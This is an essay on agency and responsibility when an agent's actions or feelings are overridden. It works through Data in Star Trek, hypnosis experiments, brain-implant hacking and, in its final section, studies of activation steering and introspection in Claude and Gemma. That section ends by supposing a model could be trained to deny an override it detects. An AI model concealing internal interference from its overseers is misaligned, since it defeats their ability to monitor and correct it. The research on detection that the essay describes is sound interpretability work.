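The closest he came was with a monkey called Ludy. Five seconds of stimulation made her stop what she was doing, turn her head, stand up, circle to the right, walk on two feet, climb a pole and come down again. She then growled, often attacked a subordinate monkey, and finally made friends with the group. The order stayed the same over 20,000 repetitions. Yet Ludy walked around obstacles and fought with her usual tactics, so she was adapting a fixed routine to her surroundings. Data's takeover had a fixed destination but no fixed order of actions.

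There are at least three ways to understand who, if anyone, was acting.

**One possibility is that nobody was acting.** *Sibling Rivalry*, a critic's essay on the episode, says Soong's subroutine turns Data into "a pure automaton" and eliminates his agency. The takeover's cleverness doesn't refute this. A car's navigation system can find a way around a closed road without judging whether the trip is worth making. The recall could have worked in the same way, by giving a destination to whatever part of Data makes plans and cutting that part off from everything he cares about. This reading requires that the process neither understood what it was doing nor could ask whether to do it. That is possible even if Data has the mind of an ordinary adult, because a process inside an adult's head need not have an adult's mind.

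The imitation of Picard's voice is the hardest detail to account for. A person who imitates his captain usually does so because he understands that it will fool others. But the process was imitating Picard to a computer, which required only information about which voice the computer would obey.

**Soong was acting through Data.** The philosopher Susan Wolf described an android that looks and behaves exactly like a human, although a programmer determines everything it thinks, chooses and does, if necessary from moment to moment. She thought we should treat it as a mechanic treats a car, rather than feel gratitude or resentment towards it as we do towards one another. The android might choose what it does, but only because somebody programmed it to make that choice, so it is "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of its programmer.

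Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* replies that this person is an operator rather than a programmer. To keep the android behaving like a human from moment to moment, he would need to see what it sees and hear what it hears. The android would then be like a remotely operated submarine in human form, and its agency would be the operator's. Anyone who shouts at it is shouting at him, so resentment makes sense.

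Wolf can be right that the android doesn't deserve resentment, and her critic can be right that the operator does. But a submarine has no mind, and the android might. Wolf also compares her android to a human being whose thoughts and movements a magician completely controls. If the android has a mind that the operator has taken over, anger at the operator shouldn't extend to the android, who is closer to being his first victim.

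Soong wasn't an operator in this sense, because he sent a signal and waited, and didn't choose Picard's voice or see the guards in the corridor. He is more like Ted, a paranoid survivalist in the same essay who rigs up a gun to shoot whoever opens his door. In a second version, Ted builds an armed robot that learns to recognise his friends, and it kills a substitute postman whose face it hasn't learned. According to the essay, Ted is responsible for what both the gun and the robot do, even though he hadn't foreseen the substitute. The essay also argues that no designed machine can be an agent, but that argument is about design rather than the recall.

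The philosopher Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for the way we can stretch a description of an act to include its results. A man who turns a key also starts his car and wakes his neighbour. We usually stop stretching the description when another person freely decides what happens next. If Soong had asked Data to come and Data had agreed to steal the ship, we would say that Data stole it. Since Data decided nothing, we can stretch "Soong sent a signal" to "Soong diverted the *Enterprise*". We can less easily stretch it to "Soong imitated Captain Picard", because Soong may not have known that anyone would imitate Picard.

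This reading therefore holds only if Soong sent the signal on purpose and nobody else made a free choice between the signal and the ship's diversion. He need not have planned the details. If he didn't know about the sick boy, he still diverted the ship, but he didn't intentionally put the boy in danger.

**A second agent may have been acting**, one that existed for a few hours and used Data's body and skills. For this to be true, the process would need coherent beliefs and aims, and some ability to treat its aim as a reason, as well as the ability to find routes. One could test for this by telling it halfway through the journey that Soong had died. A navigation routine would carry on to the planet, but an agent who was going there to see Soong would realise that there was no longer any point.

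The episode doesn't include such a test, and there is little else to suggest a second person. The process had one aim, responded to nobody, had no knowledge or talents apart from Data's, and ended when Soong restored him. The best argument for calling it someone else is that Data cared about the boy and it apparently didn't. But people in a panic also act out of character, and we don't usually conclude that somebody else did what they did. If the signal created a second agent, Soong also ended that agent when he restored Data, yet nobody on the ship considers this.

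All three readings assume that Data himself wasn't acting, and that could be wrong. A fan recap of the *Star Trek* episode describes him as "acting under compulsion". Perhaps the signal made him want to reach the planet so badly that nothing else mattered, and he used his own intelligence to get there, as he would for anything else he wanted. Delgado's experience with animals makes this more plausible, since he could get skilled behaviour only by working through what the animal wanted. If the signal worked this way, the case in "Brothers" is more like the emotion chip than like a hand closing into a fist.

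The gap in Data's memory and his silence on the bridge make it more likely that the trigger took over his body, though they don't prove it. On the simplest account, nobody inside Data was acting, and Soong used him to take the ship. This explains why the actions were intelligent without adding another mind. Suppose thieves open a vault with a bank manager's codes and a recording of her voice. They couldn't have done it without her authority, but she didn't open the vault. Data's skills are a more intimate part of him than the codes are of the manager, so the takeover looks much more like his own action. But Data is using his skills only if he has some say in their use.

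### The nearest human trigger

A hypnotist can tell a subject to open the window when he later hears a cough, and to forget the instruction. Some subjects come out of hypnosis, hear the cough and open the window. This is *post-hypnotic suggestion*, the closest thing people have to a remote trigger without an implant. Hypnosis would be an override if such a suggestion could make people do things they would otherwise refuse to do.

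Two earlier researchers, Rowland in 1939 and Young in 1952, thought they had evidence that hypnosis could do this, although they used direct commands rather than a delayed cue. Rowland asked deeply hypnotised people to pick up a rattlesnake and to throw acid at an assistant, and most of them tried. When he asked 42 other people to come to the laboratory and pick up the snake, all but one were too frightened to go near its box. Young reported similar results.

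In *Social control in the psychological experiment* (1965), Orne and Evans repeated Young's procedure in Sydney with a better comparison. They chose six students who were easy to hypnotise deeply and six who had shown no response to hypnosis. Evans told the second six to pretend to be hypnotised and try to fool an expert. Orne, who gave the commands, didn't know who was pretending.

He asked each student to do three alarming things:

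1. Pick up a red-bellied black snake, one of the most venomous in Australia. A sheet of glass that the student couldn't see protected his hand.
2. Take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with bare fingers, then wash the hand at once.
3. Throw the acid in Evans's face. Orne had secretly replaced it with a harmless liquid of the same colour.

Five of the six hypnotised students did everything they were asked to do. The sixth became upset at the sight of a harmless lizard, before the dangerous tasks began. All six pretenders tried all three tasks, and they threw the liquid more violently than the hypnotised students did.

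Students in another group knew they were an unhypnotised comparison group, and Orne behaved as though he expected them to comply. Five of the six did both tasks with the acid, though two of those five refused to touch the snake. University staff whom Orne and Evans asked informally wouldn't even take the coin out of the acid.

The students had quite a good reason for complying, as they later explained. Nearly all of them had felt safe because they were taking part in an experiment and assumed that responsible scientists wouldn't let anyone get hurt. Some thought that somebody had removed the snake's venom, and others thought that Evans would duck.

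The pretenders did the same things without being hypnotised, so the hypnotised students' obedience can't show that hypnosis overrode their judgement. The same trust in the experimenters might have produced it. But the experiment doesn't show that the hypnotised students were faking, or that hypnosis had no effect. They reported feeling more passive and less concerned about the consequences than when they were awake. Orne and Evans drew no conclusion about whether hypnosis can force someone to do harm, and doubted that a laboratory could settle it, since subjects will assume that any task is safe. Orne (1962), in *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis*, had already called the question unresolved after reviewing experiments and criminal cases.

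A judge can apply the method to an android. Before blaming the trigger for an act, he should ask whether an identical android without the trigger would have done the same in that situation. Data might well have visited Soong if Soong had written him a letter. The override in "Brothers" is believable because Data would hardly have locked out the crew and taken a dying boy with him otherwise.

### What forgetting adds

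Data remembers nothing of the takeover, which is some evidence that he wasn't the one acting but doesn't prove it. Delgado reports that stimulating the temporal lobe made some patients fumble with the surgical drapes or try to get off the operating table, and that they usually didn't remember it afterwards. But a surgeon who finishes an operation and then loses all memory of the day to a blow on the head still performed the operation. Remembering an event doesn't show that a person did it either, since people also remember what others did to them.

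In the 1690s, John Locke argued that a person is the same person as someone in the past only as far as his consciousness reaches back to that person's thoughts and actions. On this view, a man who can never recall what his body did is not the person who did it. Data might then be innocent while the memories are missing and become guilty when Soong tells him how to reach them.

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, showed what is wrong with Locke's memory test. He imagined a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, grows up to be a brave officer and ends his life as a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general isn't the same person as the boy, which is a contradiction.

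Even if Locke's theory could survive this, it wouldn't settle who took the ship, because it only covers whether Data is the same person before and after the signal. A man whose knee jerks is the same person throughout, but he doesn't kick on purpose.

Recovering the memory can tell a judge more about what happened. Orne and Evans's students could compare how they had felt under hypnosis with how they felt awake only after their amnesia was lifted the next day. Data's memory of the missing hours might contain only sights, sounds and the positions of his limbs, as if he were watching a recording, or it might include a moment when he thought about the boy and decided to go on. A memory of deciding would be strong evidence that somebody, quite possibly Data, had acted. It wouldn't be conclusive, since the man who said he was looking for his slippers might also have remembered looking for them.

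An android's memories might be files that an engineer can copy, a possibility Locke and Reid didn't have to deal with. Suppose La Forge copied Data's memories of the missing hours into another android that had spent the day in a cupboard. That android would remember imitating Picard's voice and walking past the guards, perhaps as vividly as Data does, even though it had done neither.

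## How to judge an act when the chip changes feelings or motives

When Data prepared to experiment on La Forge's brain, he could have answered Anscombe's question "Why?" with his own reason, that the results might prevent Borg deaths. Lore's carrier wave changed what Data felt but didn't move his hands, and Data prepared the experiment himself.

Behavior under an emotion chip is therefore harder to judge than behavior under a recall signal. If a machine moves somebody's limbs, we can say that he didn't act at all, but we can't say that about an android that deliberates and then does what it wants. If the android has an excuse, something must be wrong with how it acquired that desire.

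The same is true of a good person brainwashed into doing bad things, an example Richter (2026) discusses in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*. She acts on beliefs and desires, so she acts intentionally, even if we wouldn't hold her morally responsible. "Who else would act?" Richter asks. He concludes that she keeps the lower levels of autonomy, which involve carrying out and planning actions, and that only her moral autonomy is in doubt. In the terms used here, she has agency but may lack autonomy and responsibility.

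Nobody chooses to be angry when a stranger insults him, but his anger is still his own. An android's feeling could likewise be its own even if the chip caused it. A judge therefore needs some way to tell which motives belong to the agent.

### Wanting to want something

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt, who invented the story of Jones and Black, offered a way to judge such acts. People have what he calls *first-order* desires, which are desires about what to do, such as a desire to smoke. They can also have desires about their desires. A smoker may want to be rid of his craving, or at least want it not to move him to act. Frankfurt uses the term *second-order volition* for wanting a particular desire to move one to act, and he thinks having such volitions is essential to being a person.

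Frankfurt compares three drug addicts, all with an irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain but can't, so he is in some sense a bystander to what moves him. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt says the willing addict's will isn't free, because he would take the drug whichever desire he wanted to act on. But Frankfurt also says he takes it freely and is responsible for doing so, because he has made the craving his own.

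After Data first kills a Borg in anger, he resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. His pleasure in the killing troubles him, so he takes himself off duty and asks for help. Under Lore's influence, he resembles the willing addict, because he begs for more of the feelings Lore is sending him. Frankfurt's account seems to imply that Data doesn't fully endorse the anger at first, but becomes responsible once he embraces it.

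But Lore may also have caused Data to embrace his new feelings. Suppose an emotion chip gives an android a desire to hurt people, and then a desire to act on that desire. The android finds no conflict between the two and approves. By Frankfurt's test, it now acts more freely than it did when the chip supplied only the first desire, even though the chip's owner controls more of its mind. Requiring a third level of desire doesn't help, because the chip could supply that too. Frankfurt thought a person could end the series by committing himself decisively to a desire, but a chip might also produce that commitment.

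In 1975, the philosopher Gary Watson asked why second-order desires should have any special authority, since they are only more desires. He thought we should look instead at what a person values, meaning what they judge worth doing. This works well for an android whose chip makes it crave something it considers worthless, but less well for Data in "Descent", because the interference also seems to have switched off his ethical program, and with it some of the values he would have used to judge his cravings.

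Frankfurt accepted the consequence, writing in "Three Concepts of Free Action" (1975) that if someone identifies with what moves him, it doesn't matter how he came to do so. Many philosophers instead take the chip example as a reason to adopt a *historical view*, on which responsibility depends partly on how an agent came to have its values.

### What a hacker could do to a patient

Some people already have implants that can change their feelings, though much less precisely than Lore's signal. In *deep brain stimulation*, surgeons put electrodes in the brain and connect them to a pulse generator, typically in the chest. Tens of thousands of people have had it, mostly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. Doctors have also tried it for depression, anorexia and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Doctors set the strength and timing of the pulses by radio, and patients can change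 the settings within limits.

Somebody else might also send instructions to the generator. *Brainjacking* is the unauthorised control of a brain implant. In *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (2018), Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues knew of no such attack on a deep brain stimulator, but hackers had already attacked insulin pumps and pacemakers. The researchers argued that brainjacking would not always reduce a patient's autonomy.

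They distinguish two parts of autonomy. *Decisional autonomy* is making decisions in light of one's own desires and plans, and *practical autonomy* is being able to carry them out. They then consider three imaginary patients.

Alex has Parkinson's disease, and a hacker switches off the stimulator that lets him move normally. He still makes his own decisions, but he has lost practical autonomy because he can't act on many of them. Pugh and colleagues don't think this problem is peculiar to brain implants, since hacking a pacemaker could do much the same.

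Switching a device on can also reduce practical autonomy, even if the patient can then do more. Pugh and colleagues compare this to giving painkillers to a woman who has refused them because she would rather be in pain than delirious. The treatment would frustrate her decision about which matters more to her.

Carl also has Parkinson's disease. His stimulator controls his tremor but makes him hypersexual, so he uses it only at home. A hacker turns it on while Carl is running errands in town, and Carl sexually harasses somebody. The hacker has interfered with Carl's decision itself. Pugh and colleagues describe three ways to do this, if the electrodes are in a suitable place: weakening a patient's control over impulses, changing his emotions, or stimulating his reward system whenever he does what the hacker wants, so that he learns to do it again.

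It is hard to see how Carl could act autonomously on an impulse that somebody else switched on against his will. He may also not be responsible, just as someone may not be responsible for what he does after being secretly drugged. But Pugh and colleagues say that losing autonomy doesn't by itself remove responsibility. Whether a patient is responsible depends on how much control he has lost.

The hardest case is Betty, who has severe anorexia. She agreed to stimulation, and it helped her eat. She now wants to stop it because she regards anorexia as part of who she is, and her parents wonder whether they could take control of the device. Suppose they do, and Betty then wants to eat, reflects on this desire and approves of it.

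On an *internalist* account, such as Frankfurt's, that approval makes the desire hers, so her parents have increased her decisional autonomy. On an *externalist*, or historical, account, it also matters where the desire came from. If Betty objects to having acquired it through stimulation she had refused, she isn't autonomous when she eats, even if she now thinks more clearly. Without stimulation, her refusal of food could even be autonomous on some externalist accounts, provided she accepts the process that led to it and is at least minimally rational.

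Pugh and colleagues don't choose between these accounts. They do reject the view that only other people can undermine someone's autonomy, because an illness can leave a person with urges that he can't resist and doesn't want. So what matters isn't simply whether an outsider has pressed the button. Interference undermines autonomy when it:

- stops a person from carrying out his decisions, or frustrates his valid refusal;
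- damages his ability to reflect on his motives; or
- on externalist accounts, gives him motives whose origin he would object to.

A chip that changes feelings or motives can support decisional autonomy when it weakens a compulsion or relieves pain that keeps the person from reflecting. Suppose the authorities switch on a sex offender's implant without his permission. The stimulation may help him do what he wants if he rejects his urges but can't control them, but it works against what he wants if he embraces them. Even when it helps him, switching it on is still objectionable if he agreed to the implant on the understanding that he alone would control it. His individual decisions may be more autonomous even though he has less say over his life as a whole.

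This explains a good deal, but it leaves open which of Betty's judgements should be decisive. Her judgement without stimulation may be a product of anorexia, and her judgement with it is a product of the device. Data's case is easier because his views before and after Lore's influence agree about how he acted under it. He thought it was wrong to take pleasure in killing before he joined Lore, and after the influence ended he acknowledged to La Forge what he had done to him.

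### How much stimulation changes people

In the early 2000s, three interview studies reported that some Parkinson's patients had trouble adjusting to life after deep brain stimulation. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) notes that some said they no longer recognised themselves. Ethicists have since written a great deal about this, and researchers disagree about whether this literature has exaggerated the problem.

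Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, report that 21 of the 64 empirical papers counted in 2018 by one group of critics, Gilbert and colleagues, found changes in personality. Gilbert's group considered the evidence significant in only eight of the 21. These figures count papers, so they don't measure what share of patients changed, but they suggest that the worry is greater than the data support. The same imbalance appears in Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues' review (2025), *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*. Of the 77 publications they included, 65 were opinion pieces, literature reviews and the like, and only two reported original quantitative data.

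In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) found little evidence that stimulation changes basic personality traits in Parkinson's patients. For example, their corrected table, published in a *Corrigendum* (2023), lists four studies of novelty-seeking. Two found no change, the third had results that ranged from no change to a decrease, and the fourth had results that ranged from no change to an increase.

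But most of the studies were small and could have detected only large effects, and just one was a randomised trial, so little evidence of change is not good evidence that nothing changes. In 2025, *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, by Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, still described the effect on personality as unclear.

When somebody does change, the cause is also hard to identify. Parkinson's disease can make people anxious, depressed or apathetic. As Wilt and colleagues explain, the drugs that treat it can lead to gambling, hypersexuality and bingeing on sweets, and reducing the drugs after successful surgery can bring on apathy. A man who loses interest in his hobbies after an operation may be reacting to the stimulator, the illness or a smaller dose of his medicine.

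Still, in *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a 2021 interview study, a few patients and relatives described impulsiveness, irritability or excessive euphoria. One relative said a man who had never cried at films now cried straight away. Some of these changes disappeared within months, while others lasted. Shaw and colleagues also mention a woman with Tourette's syndrome who preferred her new, more "normal" self, although her family worried about changes in her political and religious views.

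Kubu and colleagues think that many supposed personality changes are really side effects, which a doctor can often correct by adjusting the device. They cite a patient who said "I wasn't me" but knew that somebody had turned up the stimulation that day and that the problem was "fixable". In psychology, personality means lasting patterns of feeling, thought and behaviour, so a brief change like this one isn't a change of personality.

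They are probably right about the word, but a brief change in motives can matter as much as a permanent one when we judge what someone does during the bad afternoon. Carl's personality might be the same the next day, but he would still have harassed somebody. Lore's signal also varied from moment to moment.

Other findings count against the idea that a device in the brain makes people feel like puppets. In Kubu and colleagues' own research, Parkinson's patients reported more control over their symptoms and lives after surgery, and still wanted to work and spend time with their families. *Becoming more oneself?*, a study of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, found that none felt alienated by the device. In an earlier study, three of 29 Parkinson's patients had difficulty accepting the device, and one of the three overcame this by making an artwork from her chest X-ray.

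In psychiatric treatment, changing a patient's feelings or motives may be the goal. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* points out that a patient freed from obsessive thoughts may behave more as he wants to. So we can't measure how much autonomy patients have lost just by counting changes. We also need to know what changed and what the patients think of it.

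### Choosing to be manic

In 2004, Leentjens and colleagues described a patient with severe Parkinson's disease. Stimulation let him move but made him manic, and treating the mania didn't work. Without stimulation, he would be bedridden for life. While he was competent to decide, his doctors asked whether he wanted to continue the stimulation and live in a psychiatric ward or stop it and stay in bed, and he chose to continue.

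Pugh and colleagues compare the patient to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without swimming to his death. The patient autonomously chose to give up some of his later capacity for autonomous choice. This may have increased his autonomy over his life as a whole, because not being bedridden was what mattered most to him. We would miss this if we judged his autonomy by his competence on a particular manic afternoon.

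The patient's choice of stimulation doesn't make every manic act equally his. Philosophers often *trace* responsibility for an act to an earlier choice, as when a drowsy driver keeps going and then crashes. This requires that the person could roughly foresee what would happen. The patient knew he would be manic, but he also agreed to live where staff could limit the harm. Someone who chose the same stimulation and then took charge of his family's savings would bear much more responsibility.

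The same reasoning applies to Data in *Generations*. He chose the emotion chip without knowing how badly it would overwhelm him, so he consented more clearly to having feelings than to everything he did because of them. After the first outburst he knew more, so continuing dangerous work would have been a different choice.

### Could a chip give the android more agency?

Glannon (2014), in *Philosophical reflections on therapeutic brain stimulation*, argues that a brain device can restore control that illness has taken away. He says patients don't need to be aware of what the electrodes are doing, any more than healthy people need to be aware of the brain activity behind their movements. If a patient endorses the mental states the device produces as the real sources of his actions, Glannon thinks those actions are autonomous and the patient can be responsible for them. *Autonomy in Depressive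 Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* argues that stimulation is more likely to help than harm a severely depressed patient's autonomy, because depression already damages it so much.

An emotion chip might do something like this even for a healthy android, because feelings help people notice reasons and give them weight. A nurse's unease may draw her attention to a patient's breathing before she can say what is wrong. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient with damage to the front of the brain who spent almost half an hour comparing two dates for an appointment. He could think of reasons for and against each but couldn't choose. When Damasio suggested the second date, the patient accepted immediately.

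Damasio's group also devised a card game in which two packs paid large prizes but lost players money in the long run. People with this kind of brain damage kept choosing from the bad packs, some even after they had worked out which packs were bad. Damasio thought they knew the danger but didn't feel it. The psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland later found that healthy players understood the packs better than the researchers had supposed, so it is less clear that feeling guided them before knowledge did. Still, it seems that a person can know a reason without being moved by it.

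On this view, an android with no emotions might overlook some reasons or give them too little weight, and the right chip would increase its agency. The chip might help Data see that someone is frightened when she is trying to hide it.

One good objection is that an android may be able to do by calculation what a human does with feelings. Data already makes decisions quickly, keeps promises and cares for his friends. A scriptwriter can easily give a fictional android these abilities, but nothing obvious rules them out in a real one. Another good objection is that feelings can also hide reasons. An angry man notices every insult and forgets that the other person has just lost a job.

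Lavazza (2018), in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, extends a real case into an imagined one about grief. A woman has a device that monitors her brain for signs of worsening depression and automatically counteracts them. She goes to a dear friend's funeral, where the device counteracts her grief as if it were a symptom of depression. She realises that she isn't really sad, and that she has said and done something inappropriate.

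She still knows that her friend is dead and that this is a reason to grieve, but she has lost the feeling that would normally have guided her behavior before she had to think about it. No one else has taken control of her, and the device may be working as its designers intended. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020), Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues interviewed a researcher who worried about the reverse, that a device might misread a patient's happiness at a family wedding as the start of mania and bring back his depression.

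It is better to judge a chip by whether the android as a whole recognises and acts on more of the reasons it has than by whether each feeling matches its occasion. A chip that makes Data afraid when there is danger and sorry when someone is hurt would help him respond to reasons, whereas Lore's signal made him feel whatever suited Lore. But a steady lift in mood, even if unrelated to anything in a depressed man's day, might also enable him to get up and answer his letters.

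### The same chip with someone else at the controls

Suppose two androids have identical emotion chips, and each feels the same sudden rage at a colleague. One turned up its own chip, while a stranger turned up the other's by remote control. The rage will affect their judgement in the same way for the next five minutes. If both throw a chair, both have exercised agency to the same degree.

The two androids differ in autonomy and responsibility. The first could consider whether this was a good time to be furious, and it decided for itself. If it knew what rage does to it, we can trace the thrown chair to that decision. It resembles a Carl who turned on his own stimulator while in town. The second android had no chance to decide, like Carl after the hacker switched on his stimulator.

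Who controls the chip still matters after the rage begins. An android that controls its own chip can turn it down when it notices that it is about to hurt someone, so its reasons can still affect what it feels. A remote controller will turn it down only if he has a reason to. Lore had good reason to keep Data's feelings strong, because they kept Data loyal. In *First Contact*, the Borg Queen turned on a chip that Data could normally control, so he could no longer decide whether to feel anything.

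Holding the controls doesn't guarantee autonomy, however. More than half of the 23 researchers in Muñoz and colleagues' study raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. Some wanted patients to be able to override unwanted stimulation, but some hesitated to give much control to patients whose devices stimulate the brain's reward system, because those patients might misuse it. An android that could give itself unlimited pleasure might soon use the control for nothing else. Each use would be the android's own act, but its earlier plans would have less and less influence on whether it used the control again.

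Letting someone else control the settings can also be sensible. Muñoz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which most patients with conventional stimulators preferred their doctors to have the main control. Data might likewise ask La Forge to keep the emotion chip below a certain level and ignore later requests to raise it. La Forge would then be acting on Data's considered instructions, whereas Lore, if he took over the chip, would be acting on his own plans even if he used the same settings and produced the same feelings.

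### Ten reasons to stop an experiment

An invented example shows how a chip can reduce responsibility without removing it. An android is about to perform an experiment that will harm a prisoner. We imagine ten versions of this situation, each with a different reason to stop, and ask whether the android would stop in each one.

| Reasons to stop | Without the chip | With the chip on and the ethical program off | With the chip on and the ethical program restored |
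|---|---|---|---|
| Four concern harm to the prisoner: death, brain damage, pain, and terror that he is hiding | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Three concern what the android owes him: he hasn't consented, he begs it to stop, and it once promised to protect him | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Three are practical: the instruments are faulty, the equipment may explode, and nobody needs the results any longer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of ten** | **9** | **3** | **7** |

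Without the chip, the android misses only the hidden terror, perhaps because it has no feelings to alert it. With the chip on and the ethical program off, it stops only if something threatens the experiment, its own safety or the usefulness of the results. It still plans well and can give reasons for what it does, but nothing about the prisoner will stop it. When the program is restored, harm and lack of consent matter to it again, but its anger still makes it ignore the prisoner's pleas and its old promise to him.

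Suppose the android *recognises* the same nine reasons in all three conditions. With the chip on and the program off, it could tell an interviewer that the prisoner may die and that this counts against going on, but it would go on anyway. It still understands the reasons, and acting on a single sufficient one is enough for Fischer and Ravizza's moderate reasons-responsiveness, so it might pass in every condition. They could still excuse it because the mechanism wasn't its own. But a pass-or-fail test can't distinguish acting on nine reasons from acting on three.

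A low score alone isn't an excuse. A ruthless scientist might also act only on the three practical reasons because he has never cared about his subjects, and most people would blame him more for that. The android has an excuse because it would have acted on nine reasons if somebody hadn't interfered in a way that bypassed its capacity to assess what was happening. Its return to seven when the ethical program comes back is further evidence that the indifference came from the interference rather than its settled character.

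This supports the view that responsibility comes in degrees. The android is most responsible if it performs the experiment without the chip, nearly as responsible if it does so with its ethical program restored, and least responsible if the program is off. We shouldn't turn the scores into percentages of blame, because the reasons aren't equally important. A prisoner's death should count for far more than faulty instruments, and an android that ignored only the death would score nine and still be dangerous.

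The example also shows why it is hard to tell which interference did the damage. When the chip is turned on while the ethical program is working, the android acts on two fewer reasons, and when the program is then switched off, it loses four more. But the table doesn't show how many reasons the android would act on with the program off and no chip. If it would act on three, the chip makes no difference once the program is off. If it would act on eight, switching off the program does little harm without the chip, and the damage comes mostly from the combination. A judge would need that number before dividing the effect between the two interferences.

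### How far Data was to blame in "Descent"

The same problem arises in "Descent", because we never see Data with his ethical program off and no added feelings. We see him with added feelings while he still appears to care about ethics, and again after the pulse restores the program while Lore's signal continues. These two stages are enough to judge his acts separately.

Data killed the first Borg in a fight, while feeling an emotion he had never felt before and had never learned to control, so he has a strong excuse for any excess. The pleasure he felt later wasn't an act, so he can't be blamed for it, though he could be blamed for how he responded to it. He mostly responded well, by telling the counsellor and leaving duty, but he was reckless to try to bring back the anger in a simulation without safety limits. He should answer for that if his ordinary judgement produced it, which seems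 likely but isn't certain. He isn't answerable for everything that followed, because he couldn't have foreseen that Lore was involved.

When the android leaves the ship with the captured Borg, his excuse depends mainly on the feelings that the prisoner's device causes. He can still explain why killing for pleasure is wrong, so he has some capacity to resist, but someone designed the temptation for him and can strengthen it at will. He bears some blame for leaving, though much less than an officer who deserts for money.

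Data's work on La Forge's brain has worse consequences, but he has a stronger excuse. Lore persuades him with an argument that he could normally weigh and reject, but because his ethical program isn't working, he can't give the danger to his friend its normal weight. Data does think about whether to go on, but this does little to make the decision his own, because he is still thinking without that program.

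After the pulse, Data resists Lore even though the emotional signal is still running, so he would have had much less excuse for continuing the experiment then.

He deserves credit for resisting, perhaps more than an unmodified android would, because resisting meant giving up the feelings he had been begging for. In Frankfurt's terms, he has become an unwilling addict again, but this time he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

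## Testing whether the agent can notice and resist the interference

Data took himself off duty after killing the Borg because he noticed that something was wrong with him, though he didn't know the cause. An android that noticed nothing would probably have stayed on duty.

An android that can tell an imposed motive from its own can give the imposed one less weight, report it to an engineer, or ask somebody else to take over. What it notices also affects how much we should blame it. If it knows a chip is causing its rage and it could keep its temper, it has a weaker excuse for throwing a chair than if it thinks a colleague provoked it.

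Suppose a stranger turns up an android's emotion chip during a meeting. Four abilities could help the android:

- detecting that something is wrong, even if it can't say what;
- naming what has changed, in this case that it has become angry;
- locating the source, which is the chip and not the colleague who is talking; and
- resisting, for example by keeping its temper or leaving the room.

People can have some of these abilities without the others. A drunk man may know he is drunk, and why, and still be unable to walk straight. A woman who is short with her children after a bad day may calm down once she notices her anger, even if she never works out that her boss caused it.

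There are no androids to test, but researchers have tested versions of all four abilities in language models, the programs behind chatbots.

### Putting a concept into a language model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and recalculates them layer by layer before it produces each word. *Steering* alters these activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour. It resembles an override because it changes what the model does without changing its input text.

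Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used steering to test whether Claude, the family of models made by the company Anthropic, could report such a change:

1. He asked the model to tell him about a word, such as "dust", and recorded its activations just before it answered. Subtracting the average for other words left a pattern that stood for dust.
2. In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so in some trials but not others. He asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
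3. In some trials, he added the pattern for dust to the activations while the model dealt with this question.
4. Another model judged the replies. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, name it correctly and make sense.

The order matters in the last step because once a model has started talking about dust, it can infer from its own words that something is pushing it towards dust, as any reader could.

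Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiment, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one. The injections also produced no extra yes answers to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making the model say yes.

The model usually failed to notice weak injections, and very strong ones took over its reply or turned it into nonsense. Sometimes the model denied noticing anything even though its reply showed the effect. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it replied that it detected no injected thought and that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

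The model also did much worse without a warning. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the injected concept. An android at work would normally have no warning either.

Opus 4.1 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones might do better. Outside researchers can't alter Claude's activations, so most later studies use models that anyone can download.

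### Noticing something without knowing what it is

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's test on large downloadable models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as "apple", and came sooner than their correct answers. Similarly, a woman woken in the night may know that a noise woke her and guess that it was the cat because it usually is.

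*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) helps to explain this. Google's Gemma 3 27B uses largely different parts of its network to detect an injection and to name it. During detection, some parts respond to the disturbance and suppress later parts that would otherwise produce the answer "no".

A model's training affects whether it reports an injection. Before Gemma was trained to act as an assistant, it reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, so its reports were no evidence of an injection. The assistant version detected 10.8% of injections and gave no false alarms. When the researchers removed its tendency to refuse requests, it detected 63.8%, and the false alarm rate rose to 7.3%.

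An android's makers might therefore train it to deny an override that it can detect. If it says it feels normal, it may only be repeating what they trained it to say.

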